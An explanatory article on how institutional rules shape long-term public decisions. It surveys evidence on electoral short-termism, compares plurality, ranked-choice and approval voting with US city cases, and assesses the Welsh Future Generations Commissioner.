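# Institutional design for better decisions: voting rules, accountability and representing future generations

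## What makes an institution decide well, and why do elections favour the short term?

Institutional design is the choice of rules for public bodies: who sits on them, how votes turn into seats, how long officials serve, what they must find out before they act, and who can remove them. Political scientists and economists have mostly studied what such rules do for people alive now. A smaller literature, to which philosophers also contribute, concerns people not yet born. Pension law, flood defences, public debt and climate policy will affect them, but they have no vote. A few countries have created offices to represent them, and scholars have proposed many more changes than any government has tried.

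Effective Thesis, an organisation that steers students towards high-impact research, recommends the subject in two of its profiles. *Improving institutional decision-making* asks which political systems give most weight to long-run outcomes, whether electoral pressure makes democracies more short-sighted than other states, and whether there is a case for giving future generations a vote. *Improving voting methods* asks which methods would work better than the common rule that the candidate with the most votes wins, and how a voting system could reflect the interests of people who cannot yet take part.

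### Competence and purpose

Effective Thesis distinguishes two meanings of "better decisions", following the Effective Institutions Project, a working group on reforming powerful organisations. Decision quality is how competently an institution pursues its goals, whatever they are. Value alignment is how far those goals serve the common good. A tobacco company with excellent market forecasts and shrewd lawyers has decision quality without value alignment. A relief charity that wants to save lives, but sends its money wherever the most vivid news pictures come from, has good goals but pursues them badly.

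The questions of an institution's competence and its purpose overlap. Moss, Clayton and Green, who set out to coordinate work in this field within the effective altruism movement, break decision quality into six parts: framing the decision, defining goals and values, generating options, gathering information, reasoning soundly, and committing to act. Because the list includes goals and values, this account of competence already covers part of the question of purpose. They also describe the aim as alignment with effective altruist values, which is narrower than "the common good" and easier to dispute.

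The same difficulty affects the term political short-termism, which means sacrificing later benefits by giving near-term ones more weight than they deserve. How much weight they deserve is a moral question, and a government that puts its present citizens first may not be making a mistake by its own standards. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it. John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, argue that future people matter as much as we do and will probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. People don't have to accept longtermism to criticise a government that neglects its levees, and most of the evidence below concerns delays of a few years or decades.

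### Three kinds of cause

John and MacAskill, both philosophers, sort the causes of short-termism by what political actors know, what they want, and what their institutions reward.

Some neglect of the future comes from ignorance. Distant effects are harder to predict, so even a well-meaning minister will give them less weight, which is justified up to a point. People also make errors that can't be justified this way, such as relying on the recent past because they can see it. For example, John and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers may have assumed the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS instead of forecasting from its own reproduction number and fatality rate.

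Even an official who knows exactly what a policy will do in forty years may care less about those effects than about its immediate ones, either because she is impatient or because the friends, family and neighbours she wants to help are all alive today.

Institutions can lead even well-informed, well-meaning officials to decide badly. Elections are the standard example, because politicians who want to keep their seats favour benefits that voters will notice before polling day and hide or defer the costs. John and MacAskill put the usual horizon of elected officials at two to five years. They also identify other pressures, including budget estimates that stop after a few years and the lack of any way to bind a later government to an earlier one's promise. Their proposed remedies range from research offices inside government to a legislative chamber for the future.

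The argument that elections favour the short term assumes that voters reward near-term results, that politicians respond to this reward, and that their response steers them away from work whose benefits arrive late. Researchers have tested all three claims, with mixed results.

### What voters reward

Natural disasters make a good test because they occur regardless of who is in office, and a government can spend money before or after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election returns, federal spending and disaster damage for 3,141 US counties (excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county) across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how the incumbent party's share of a county's vote changed with spending over the previous three years, controlling for the damage, the party's earlier share, fixed differences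 between counties and nationwide changes between elections.

Relief spending won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 a head went with a gain of 0.77 percentage points in the county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Federal budgets also favoured relief, which received an average of $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

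Yet preparedness spending was better value. They estimate that increasing it by 1% cut later damage by about 0.105%. Damage in the three years before each election from 1996 to 2004 averaged $47 billion, so that 1%, or $6.7 million, saved about $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting benefits in later election cycles, with 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation, raises the saving to about $15 per dollar. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error two-fifths of its size. It is also an average, so the next project funded would return somewhat less.

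The word "myopic" in the title of Healy and Malhotra's paper fits their own checks poorly. If voters were short-sighted, spending in the final year before an election should have won more votes than spending over three years, but it won about the same. Voters also did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They did reward money paid directly to individuals, but not relief for collective purposes such as clearing debris. This looks more like a preference for private payments over public goods than for the present over the future, although two or three years may be too short a span to reveal a preference for the present.

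More recent work suggests that voters may not be indifferent to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% put prevention before relief and 20% put relief first. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The researchers also described hypothetical governors seeking re-election, explaining that extra spending meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. Voters also approved nine of the 11 legislative referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found between 1990 and 2022 (82%), compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general.

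Eleven referendums is a small sample, and sponsors can wait for a flood before they call one. The survey respondents were not a random sample either. The larger difference from the 2009 result is that the survey told people what each governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this gap in information explains why prevention goes unrewarded, and they cite earlier research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If they are right, elections favour the short term here mainly because voters seldom see preparation and politicians misread the public.

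### Impatience or doubt

In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tested what voters think about benefits that everyone agrees will come late, a question that disaster spending leaves open. Their experiment concerned Social Security, the American state pension. An earlier version, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), gives the full design and covers the first 1,067 respondents. Each respondent read a short brief explaining that the scheme would run short of money and that everyone would then face higher taxes and lower benefits. A reform could prevent this but would require smaller sacrifices now. The researchers randomly varied whether the crisis was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

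Delay reduced support moderately. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 lower when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were 5 years away, about the same as the difference associated with having a college degree. Among respondents who thought that government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay fell by 18 points out of 100 as the benefits became more distant. Those who thought it wasted only some, or little, showed no detectable response to the delay. This suggests that distrust explains the effect better than impatience does, because impatient people should discount a late benefit whether or not they trust the government.

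That contrast deserves some caution because, in the 2008 version, it was not statistically significant on the broader measures. It was sharpest on one of three questions about trust and one of three about support, among respondents who had read no reassurance that the plan would work. The 2012 article added a second wave of respondents and kept the conclusion that citizens discount later benefits largely because they doubt that the policy will work or that later politicians will keep the bargain. It found little sign of impatience.

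This distinction matters for design because nobody knows how to make voters more patient by law, but a government can make its promises harder to break. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) describe follow-up studies in which Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the money would go into a trust fund reserved by law for that purpose.

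Perhaps people discount late benefits because they expect to be dead by then. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this in Britain with 2,405 respondents in three age groups. Each chose eight times between two imaginary life-saving policies that differed in cost, number of lives saved and years until the benefit arrived. Respondents consistently preferred earlier benefits. Among people aged 55 and over, delaying the benefit from 10 years to 50 cut the chance of choosing a policy by 19 percentage points, and delaying it to 100 years cut it by 32.

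But support did not drop sharply at the point where a respondent's own life would probably end. Among those aged 20 to 34, support fell by 4 points between 50 and 65 years, the step that crosses that point, and by 12 points between 65 and 100 years. Parents answered much like everyone else. The number of lives saved mattered more than the timing, as people much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their lifetimes. Barnfield thinks doubt about distant promises is the likelier explanation, though his experiment did not measure doubt. Respondents also gave up nothing by being generous, so their answers may overstate their generosity. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with an electorate that cares only about itself and the present.

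### What a longer term does to a legislator

Politicians' behaviour matters as well as voters'. Argentina has twice assigned legislators terms of different lengths at random, which lets researchers study how term length affects what politicians do. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* summarises Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi's research on both occasions. When democracy returned in 1983, voters filled the whole lower house at once. To restore the normal staggered calendar, a public lottery in January 1984 gave half of the 254 deputies two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. In December 2001, another lottery gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years.

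Dal Bó and Rossi compared the members' work over the first two years, when all of them were in office. Deputies with four-year terms scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an index of effort than deputies with shorter terms, and senators with longer terms scored 0.46 higher than senators with shorter ones. The four-year deputies attended 57% of committee meetings, compared with 51% for the other deputies, and got nearly twice as many of their own bills passed.

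The evidence suggests that campaigning does not explain why members with short terms did less work. Senators with six-year terms outworked those with four-year terms when neither group had an election near, and the gap between deputies did not widen in the second year, as the short-term group's election approached. The effect was also larger for members in competitive seats, who could not count on re-election. The 2008 working paper, *Term Length and The Effort of Politicians*, concludes that an "investment logic" had overcome the "accountability logic", meaning that people put more work into a project when they expect to be there for the result.

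This is the best causal evidence that frequent elections discourage slow work, but it has limits. Attendance and bills measure effort, not whether the resulting laws were designed for a longer term. Argentine voters also choose between closed party lists, so deputies answer to the people who draw up the lists as much as to the public. And the comparison is between two-year terms and terms of four or six years, so it provides little evidence about interests a century away.

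### Can voters judge the past?

Electoral accountability is the control voters have over politicians through their power to re-elect or remove them. It could in principle protect the future too, if voters remembered who had prepared well and who had not. To do that, voters must distinguish the effects of a government's actions from bad luck, and the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that they cannot. Their best-known example is a series of fatal shark attacks on the New Jersey shore in 1916. Southern Fried Science's *How the summer of sharks reshaped our understanding of US presidential elections* recounts their estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in beach communities by about ten percentage points that November, although presidents cannot control sharks.

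Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, compiled data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county returns for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012. They found no systematic effect of attacks on the vote. Achen and Bartels's New Jersey result also shrank when Fowler and Hall changed the statistical specification. Achen and Bartels had reported a p-value of about .01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect once in a hundred times. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* gives a better figure as about .32, or one time in three.

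Achen and Bartels replied that they had claimed only that these attacks, in a summer resort economy, swayed an election, not that shark attacks generally do. Southern Fried Science says the two sides have drifted towards that position. The argument continues in *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), which returns to the 1916 vote and the shore's tourist trade. Critics have raised similar objections to the claim that voters punish incumbents when the local college football team loses.

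One disputed election is too little evidence to conclude that voters in general are blind. But even voters who are not blind may still be unable to judge long-term policy well, because a voter with perfect judgement has to decide at the next election, usually years before anyone can tell whether a reservoir or a pension reform works.

### Do autocracies plan further ahead?

There is little evidence that governments without elections look further ahead than those with them, and Effective Thesis lists the comparison as an open question. *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (Jacobs, 2016) points to substantial variation in how willing democratic governments are to invest in long-term goods. All of these governments hold elections, so something else must account for the differences, which casts doubt on a simple link between elections and short horizons.

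Abolishing elections does not remove the other causes either. An autocrat faces the same uncertainty about the future and has his own friends and relatives to please. The Argentine lotteries suggest that politicians take a longer view when they expect to still be in office, and a ruler who fears a coup may be less sure of that than a senator with a six-year term. A secure ruler may be more sure of it, but his subjects cannot hold him or his successor to a promise, and doubt about promises seems to be why citizens are reluctant to support long-term policy. These are arguments by analogy. Constitutions are not randomly assigned to countries, and states that choose their rulers differently also differ in wealth, age and many other things that affect how far ahead a government can plan.

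## Do different voting rules lead to better decisions?

The same voters can elect different people depending on how officials count the ballots. Some reformers want a count that favours candidates whom most people can accept, hoping such candidates will govern better. Others want to give more votes to people who may care more about the future. American cities and states have tried the first idea, while the second exists mainly in surveys, laboratory games and philosophical argument.

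### One electorate, three winners

Suppose 100 voters are choosing between A, B and C. Forty rank A first, then B, then C. Thirty-five rank C first, then B, then A. The other 25 rank B first, then C, then A.

Suppose 100 voters choose among three candidates. Forty like A best, 35 like C best and 25 like B best, and the 60 who prefer B or C all put A last. Under plurality voting, each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, so A wins with 40 votes. Under ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates, and officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. B is eliminated first, all 25 ballots go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

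Yet B would beat either rival in a two-way race, A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Voting theorists call such a candidate a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects such a candidate whenever one exists.

Under approval voting, each voter may approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins, so the result depends on how many voters approve a second choice. In the table, B's own supporters approve only B.

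| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Ranked-choice, final round | 40 | out | 60 | C |
| Approval, if 15 A voters and 20 C voters also approve B | 40 | 60 | 35 | B |
| Approval, if everyone approves one candidate | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |

C's supporters have a good reason to approve B, because otherwise A, their last choice, wins. If sixteen of them did so, B would beat A by 41 votes to 40. A's supporters have the opposite incentive if they expect A to lead, because approving B could only help B defeat A.

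Something close to this happened in 2022 in Alaska's first ranked-choice election, for its US House seat. According to Reason, the Democrat Mary Peltola won 40.2% of first-round votes, the Republican Sarah Palin 31.2% and another Republican, Nick Begich, 28.5%. Begich was eliminated. Only half of his voters had ranked Palin second, while about 30% had chosen Peltola and 21% had ranked nobody else, so Peltola won with 51.5%. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) treat the race as a sign that ranked-choice voting may fail to elect the candidate a majority prefers.

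### What the theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet four modest conditions at once. The method would have to produce a consistent collective ranking however voters rank the candidates. If every voter prefers X to Y, it must rank X above Y. Its ordering of X and Y must depend only on how voters rank those two. No single voter may dictate the result.

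Plurality voting breaks the third condition in the example. A finishes ahead of C when B runs, but C beats A by 60 to 40 if B withdraws, even though no voter has changed their mind about A or C. Ranked-choice voting also breaks the condition, because C wins when A runs but B would win if A withdrew.

Approval ballots aren't rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them directly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved another limit on voting rules. If a rule picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and at least three candidates could win, then either one voter always decides the winner or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences. In the ranked-choice example, eight of A's supporters could put B first. A would then have 32 votes, B 33 and C 35, so A would be eliminated and B would beat C. Those eight would get their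 second choice instead of their last. Gibbard's version also covers approval voting, where a voter's best ballot can depend on how other people vote.

The theorems rule out a perfect voting method, but they don't imply that all methods are equally bad. How often the problems arise depends on how people actually vote.

### Fargo's experiment and its end

Fargo, North Dakota, was the first American city to adopt approval voting. Candidates had been winning seats on its commission with small shares of the vote in crowded fields. A task force met ten times in 2016 and 2017 and recommended the change, but the commission took no action, so residents put the proposal on the ballot in November 2018. It passed by 30,092 votes to 17,282, according to *Approval Voting in North Dakota*, a briefing that opponents of a ban on approval voting submitted to state legislators in 2025.

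Much of the evidence on how approval voting worked in Fargo comes from campaigners. Raleigh (2020) wrote *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* for the Center for Election Science, which promotes the method. In the June 2020 race for two commission seats, voters approved an average of 1.8 candidates, and the winners were approved by 44% and 42% of voters. The article first gave higher figures because it used a count of 18,805 ballots instead of the correct 23,819. The Center corrected it in 2024. The Center's poll of 505 likely voters found that 71% thought the method was easy and 62% liked it.

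In 2022, Fargo Mayor Tim Mahoney won re-election against six challengers with approval from 65% of voters, while the runner-up had 32%. The two city commission winners in 2024 had 46.3% and 44.5%, according to *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024) on approval.vote, a website that publishes detailed results of approval elections.

These percentages are easy to misread, because allowing more marks on each ballot raises every candidate's share of ballots whether or not the winner changes. KVRR's *Mahoney reelected mayor with more than double the votes of runner-up* gave the mayor "over 40 percent of the vote", which is his share of all approvals cast. Gall (2025), in *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, contrasted winners on about 17% in 2018 with winners on about 45% in 2024, but the 2018 figure appears to be a share of votes, while the 2024 figure is a share of voters.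 Fargo's voters cast an average of 1.6 votes each in 2018, when they could choose two commissioners, so 17% of votes would mean support from about 27% of voters. Support would still have risen by 2024, but by much less than the reported percentages suggest.

The state legislature passed a ban in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. In December 2024 the North Dakota Attorney General's *Fargo’s Home Rule Charter and Ordinance Regarding Its Approval Voting Election Procedure* (2024) concluded that the city's powers of self-government let its ordinance override conflicting state election law. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) then prohibited approval and ranked-choice voting for every local, state and federal office and voided any conflicting city ordinance. The House passed it 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8, and a new governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed it in April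 2025. The secretary of state supported the ban, although Kiowa County Press reported that he testified Fargo's system had created no issues.

Approval voting is now banned in Fargo. In June 2026 the city elected Josh Boschee, its first mayor since the ban, with 46.71% of 21,627 votes in a field of five, according to *North Dakota Election Results*. That count doesn't show how many voters found him acceptable, or whether more would have accepted another candidate.

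### St. Louis and the single approval

St. Louis, Missouri, uses approval voting only to choose two finalists, who then compete in a runoff. The reform responded to concerns about race as well as crowded ballots. According to the Center for Election Science's *St. Louis, MO*, 68% of voters in the 2017 mayoral contest chose black candidates, but they split their votes and a white candidate won. Voters adopted the new system in 2020 with 68% support and voted to keep it in 2022. Missouri banned approval and ranked-choice voting in 2024 but exempted St. Louis (The Beacon, 2024).

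In the March 2021 primary, 44,571 voters gave 69,661 approvals to four candidates, an average of 1.56 per voter. Tishaura Jones received approvals from 57% of voters, Cara Spencer from 46%, Lewis Reed from 39% and Andrew Jones from 14%. Tishaura Jones then beat Spencer in the runoff by 30,166 votes to 27,865. Voters who approved of more than one candidate may have decided whether Spencer or Reed reached the runoff, but this can't be checked because the ballots did not record anyone's favourite.

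Four years later, voters approved fewer candidates on average. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) counts 48,908 approvals on 34,945 ballots, or 1.4 per ballot, and 67.2% of voters approved only one candidate. Spencer received approvals from 68% of voters and Mayor Jones from 33%. The same figures imply that, among voters who approved only one candidate, about 62% chose Spencer and 29% chose Jones, so the extra approvals probably did not change who reached the runoff. Spencer won the runoff with 64.1%. St. Louis Magazine's *Spencer topples Jones in St. Louis mayor’s race rematch* attributes much of the swing to scandals in the Jones administration and the city's failure to clear streets after a snowstorm.

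If every voter approved only one candidate, approval voting would work the same way as plurality voting. Critics say it is heading that way, and that candidates encourage it. Smith (2022), who supports approval voting, tries to rebut this criticism in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*. He quotes Mahoney as saying during his campaign, "I would probably bet that every candidate says just vote once." Smith argues that when only two or three candidates can win, a well-informed voter should approve one or two of them, so sensible voting would produce an average near 1.5 approvals per voter.

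His arithmetic is sound, but we cannot tell from an average whether voters were being shrewd, liked only one candidate or feared hurting their favourite. The method can still be useful when the average is low. In the 100-voter example, B wins comfortably with 1.35 approvals per ballot and narrowly with 1.16, provided the extra approvals go to B. The 38 races on approval.vote average 1.3. Extra approvals matter most when they come from supporters of weaker candidates. In St. Louis in 2025, 84% of voters who approved the third-placed candidate, Michael Butler, also approved someone else.

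Voters seem more willing to express a second choice when doing so cannot hurt their first. Ranked-choice voting meets this condition because officials look at a voter's second choice only after eliminating the first. New America's *The Voting Experience* cites an exit poll from New York's 2021 ranked-choice primary for mayor in which 88.5% of respondents said they had ranked at least two candidates.

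### Does ranked-choice voting change policy?

Supporters of ranked-choice voting expect it to reduce polarisation, because candidates who need second choices have a reason to court their rivals' supporters. The best evidence on what happens after the election is discouraging. *The Effects of Ranked Choice Voting on Substantive Representation* (Vishwanath, 2025) found no evidence that ranked-choice voting changed city finances or the ideology of city councils, or that it brought either closer to local opinion. Legislators who served before and after the change voted much the same way under both systems.

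Vishwanath's 2021 brief for the Electoral Reform Research Group, an earlier version of the study, compared nine cities, including San Francisco, Minneapolis and Portland, Maine, with a statistical estimate of how each would have developed had it kept plurality voting. A few areas of spending changed. Spending on parks, education and police, for example, grew less than expected, but the changes formed no clear pattern. Most of the nine cities lean strongly to the left, so the result may not apply to places where the parties compete closely.

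Evidence from states is more hopeful but weaker. Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)* summarises a 2025 article by Rachel Hutchinson and Benjamin Reilly on Maine's two seats in the US House. After Maine adopted RCV, the member for the competitive district co-sponsored more bills with the other party, while the member for the safe district did not. Hutchinson and Reilly leave open whether RCV caused this or places with many centrist voters are more likely to adopt it. Another study on the list found more centrist winners and more moderate policy in Alaska, but Alaska replaced its party primaries at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

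Condorcet methods, which elect any candidate who would beat each rival head to head, may not produce much more moderate winners than ranked-choice voting. Atkinson and colleagues simulated elections in every state from a survey of more than 50,000 voters. Ranked-choice winners were further from the state's median voter than winners under other ranked methods, especially in the most polarised states. But the model assumed that every voter knew where all the candidates stood and ranked them all. When McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* with more realistic behaviour, including ballots that rank only some candidates, the difference largely disappeared. *Finding Condorcet*, also on Ballotpedia's list, reviewed American elections and almost 200 foreign ones and found that ranked-choice voting almost always elects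 the candidate who would win every head-to-head contest, so the Alaskan case appears to be rare.

These studies measure how moderate the winners are, how much cities spend, and how closely policy follows public opinion, but none measures the quality of decisions. A council can follow public opinion closely and still choose a bad project. A direct test would compare something like cities' cost overruns or the accuracy of their budget forecasts before and after a change of voting rule. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that better voting rules lead to better decisions rests on the assumption that broadly acceptable politicians are also more competent.

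### Votes on behalf of the future

Moderate winners may not be far-sighted either, because everyone who votes for them is alive now. Some proposals would therefore change who holds the votes. Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, gives parents extra proxy votes to cast on their children's behalf. In *Is Demeny Voting the Answer to Low Fertility in Japan?* (2009), Reiko Aoki and Rhema Vaithianathan calculated that it would raise Japanese parents' share of the vote from about a quarter to more than a third, roughly the same as the share held by people over 55.

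Giving parents extra votes changes the outcome only if parents vote differently from everyone else. For example, if 30 of 100 voters are parents with one child each, a long-term reform backed by 60% of the parents and 40% of the others loses with 46% of the vote. A second vote for each parent would raise support to 64 votes out of 130, or 49%, and the reform would still lose. In practice the effect may be even smaller, because Barnfield's British experiment found that parents weigh distant benefits much as others do.

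The extra vote might still change how a parent thinks by reminding her whose interests it represents. It might also backfire if she casts it for her child and then feels free to use her own vote more selfishly. Effective Thesis lists two experiments that examine this directly: *Hearing the Voice of Future Generations* (2015), a laboratory trial of Demeny voting by Yoshio Kamijo, Yoichi Hizen and Tatsuyoshi Saijo, and a 2020 study by Kamijo, Teruyuki Tamura and Hizen of how proxy votes affect parents' altruism towards future generations. Neither includes the parties and campaigns that would compete for the new votes in a real election.

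William MacAskill has proposed age-weighted voting, which would count younger people's votes more heavily. In the version he sketched in 2019, the vote of someone aged 18 to 27 would count six times as much as that of someone aged 68 or over, with the weight falling each decade in between. Younger people will live with the results for longer, so even a selfish young voter has reason to care about the 2070s. MacAskill also argued that the scheme treats people equally over a whole life, because everyone who lives long enough has each weight in turn.

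His co-author Tyler John objects that the young may be poor proxies for later generations. A 20-year-old's self-interest extends perhaps 60 or 70 years, which helps with pensions and some climate policy but does little for anyone born in 2200. It also isn't clear that the young are more altruistic towards such people. In the comments on *Institutions for Future Generations* (John 2019), one person reported a nationally representative survey that found no evidence that younger people were more likely to think future people equally deserving of help, although older people did put more priority on people alive today. Another pointed to a quick review of psychological research suggesting that older people discount the future less, which would be a reason to give their votes more weight instead. These are informal reports on a web forum, but they mean that anyone who assumes the young are more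 far-sighted should have to provide evidence for it.

### When a group votes on what to leave behind

The best-known experiment on voting and later generations appeared in *Cooperating with the Future*, a 2014 *Nature* paper by Oliver Hauser and colleagues. They recruited people online to play in groups of five and gave nobody extra votes. Each group received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20 and exchange them for money. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Later players had no way to reward or punish earlier ones.

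When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool within a few generations. Most people took a sustainable amount, but a greedy minority took enough to destroy it. For example, if four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total of 60 destroys the pool.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal, the middle one when the five are put in order. With the same five people, the median is 10, the total is 50 and the pool survives. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool. Voting restrained greedy players and reassured those who were willing to hold back only if others did too. But when some players could ignore the result, the pool usually collapsed.

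The main result was among the 13 that replicated when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples in 2018.

The game compares a binding vote with no collective decision, so its results don't show whether plurality, approval or ranked-choice voting works best. Its players also knew exactly how much they could take without harming the next group, whereas governments argue for years about how much they can safely take from a fishery or a pension fund. Finally, using the median protects later groups only if most voters want to protect them, because if three of the five players propose taking 20, everyone has to take 20.

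## What have commissioners for future generations achieved?

A legislature can also appoint someone to argue for people not yet born, without changing its voting rules. Wales has had such an official since 2016, and over the past two years auditors, campaigners and a parliamentary committee have tried to assess what difference the post has made.

### How the Welsh law works

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet today's needs without compromising later generations' ability to meet theirs. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), lists 55 bodies under this duty, including ministers, councils, health boards and the National Library. Each must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven goals for Wales: prosperity, resilience, better health, greater equality,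 global responsibility, cohesive communities, and a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language. Each body must also say how it will fund the work and when it expects to finish, and report on progress every year.

The Act also prescribes five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and involvement. A council may still close a swimming pool, for example, but it should first weigh this year's saving against later needs and ask whether keeping the pool open would prevent ill health. It should also check how the closure would affect its other objectives and those of the local health board, ask whether the board would share the cost, and involve the people who swim there.

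Two officials, the Future Generations Commissioner and the Auditor General for Wales, check on the public bodies. Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her. The commissioner advises public bodies and monitors whether they are meeting their objectives. The Auditor General examines whether they applied the five ways of working when they set those objectives and planned how to meet them. If a council aims to reduce childhood obesity, the commissioner looks at whether it is succeeding, while the Auditor General looks at whether it considered prevention and involved parents when it made the plan. Because the roles overlap, the two offices have signed a memorandum on who does what.

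### A review from start to finish

The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, an investigation into whether a public body takes account of the long-term effects of its actions. Bodies under review must take part and supply evidence. Howe first used this power to examine what public bodies buy. She chose nine that together spent £6.3 billion a year, according to Wales247, and worked with Cardiff University to assess how far the Act had influenced their spending.

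Howe published her findings shortly before the 2021 Senedd election. She said that public services often spent money on buildings, goods and services in ways that did not serve future generations, and that the Welsh Government was failing to give clear leadership. In her report, *Procuring well-being in Wales*, she asked senior leaders to review how they buy things. The public bodies then had to respond in writing.

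Accounts differ on how binding such recommendations are. Minnis writes that public bodies must take "all reasonable steps" to follow them. In evidence for the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), Walker said that bodies must respond but are "not required to deliver". The Act sets no penalty for refusing and gives the commissioner no specific power to take a body to court over it.

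In 2023 Wales introduced a legal duty of socially responsible procurement. In a written answer to the Senedd (2026), the outgoing Welsh Government called the commissioner's work "a leading contributory factor" in creating it. That would be substantial influence for a non-binding review, but the claim comes from the government that funds the commissioner's office. The new duty also doesn't show that councils now buy better food or build better schools.

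Howe's other review, *A government fit for future generations* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2022), examined the Welsh Government itself. It credited the Act with helping to move the public sector away from short-termism and from departments working in isolation. The government said in a written answer that the review led directly to a Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan, which it described as a significant internal reform.

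The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that section 20 reviews are rare and use a lot of resources, and that it is unclear whether they have changed anything. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. She may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check this.

Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, announced a third review, on energy, in July 2026. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported that he would spend the summer asking public bodies, businesses and community groups for their views before deciding the review's focus. By mid-November he had launched the formal review, which looks at how to speed up renewable energy and get the most benefit for communities.

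### The ten-year verdicts

In his April 2025 report *No time to lose*, the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded that the Act was changing conversations, longer-term planning and some day-to-day decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and the health system had "some way to go".

Walker's *Future Generations Report 2025*, from the same month, made 50 recommendations, including a formal review of the Act and a protected budget for prevention that would grow over time. He later told the Senedd committee that public bodies were getting better at applying the Act but that Wales was "not on track" to achieve the seven goals.

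The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee gathered evidence from May to December 2025, receiving 59 written submissions, holding five days of hearings and hearing from nearly 350 members of the public. It found good practice in some areas but concluded that "system-wide change is proving to be elusive". The Senedd's news release about the report is titled *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), which is harsher than the report's own wording.

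Few of the citizens who took part had heard of the Act. They liked its aims once someone explained them, but many described consultations as tokenistic. Similarly, Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University found that public bodies had made either no changes or only simple ones to how they involve people.

The committee considered prevention the most pressing problem. The Welsh Sports Association told it that public bodies too often respond to short-term financial pressure by cutting services that the law does not require but that have long-term benefits. The government rejected recommendations from both Walker and Crompton to do more to encourage preventive spending. It said that ring-fencing money restricts local managers, and that prevention is hard to separate out as a budget line because it should influence every decision. The committee accepted that ring-fencing has risks, but it reasonably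 rejected the claim that prevention is too hard to isolate, since a government that doesn't know how much it spends on prevention can't tell whether that spending is rising. American budgets favour disaster relief over preparation, and Welsh public bodies seem to face a similar pressure even though the law requires them to resist it.

Expectations of the commissioner should take account of the size of the office. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that it receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000. Witnesses generally thought the office was good value, but many of them work with it or receive its advice. Crompton said that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to assess the Act's value for money properly.

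### Which decisions did the Act change?

Several witnesses, including Howe, said it is hard to prove that the Act caused any particular decision. For example, in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport, which Howe had opposed. He cited both its cost and its environmental damage, so he might have rejected it without the Act. The argument continued after his decision. *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reports that Walker urged a new government in October 2026 not to "take Wales backwards" as it prepared an announcement on the motorway.

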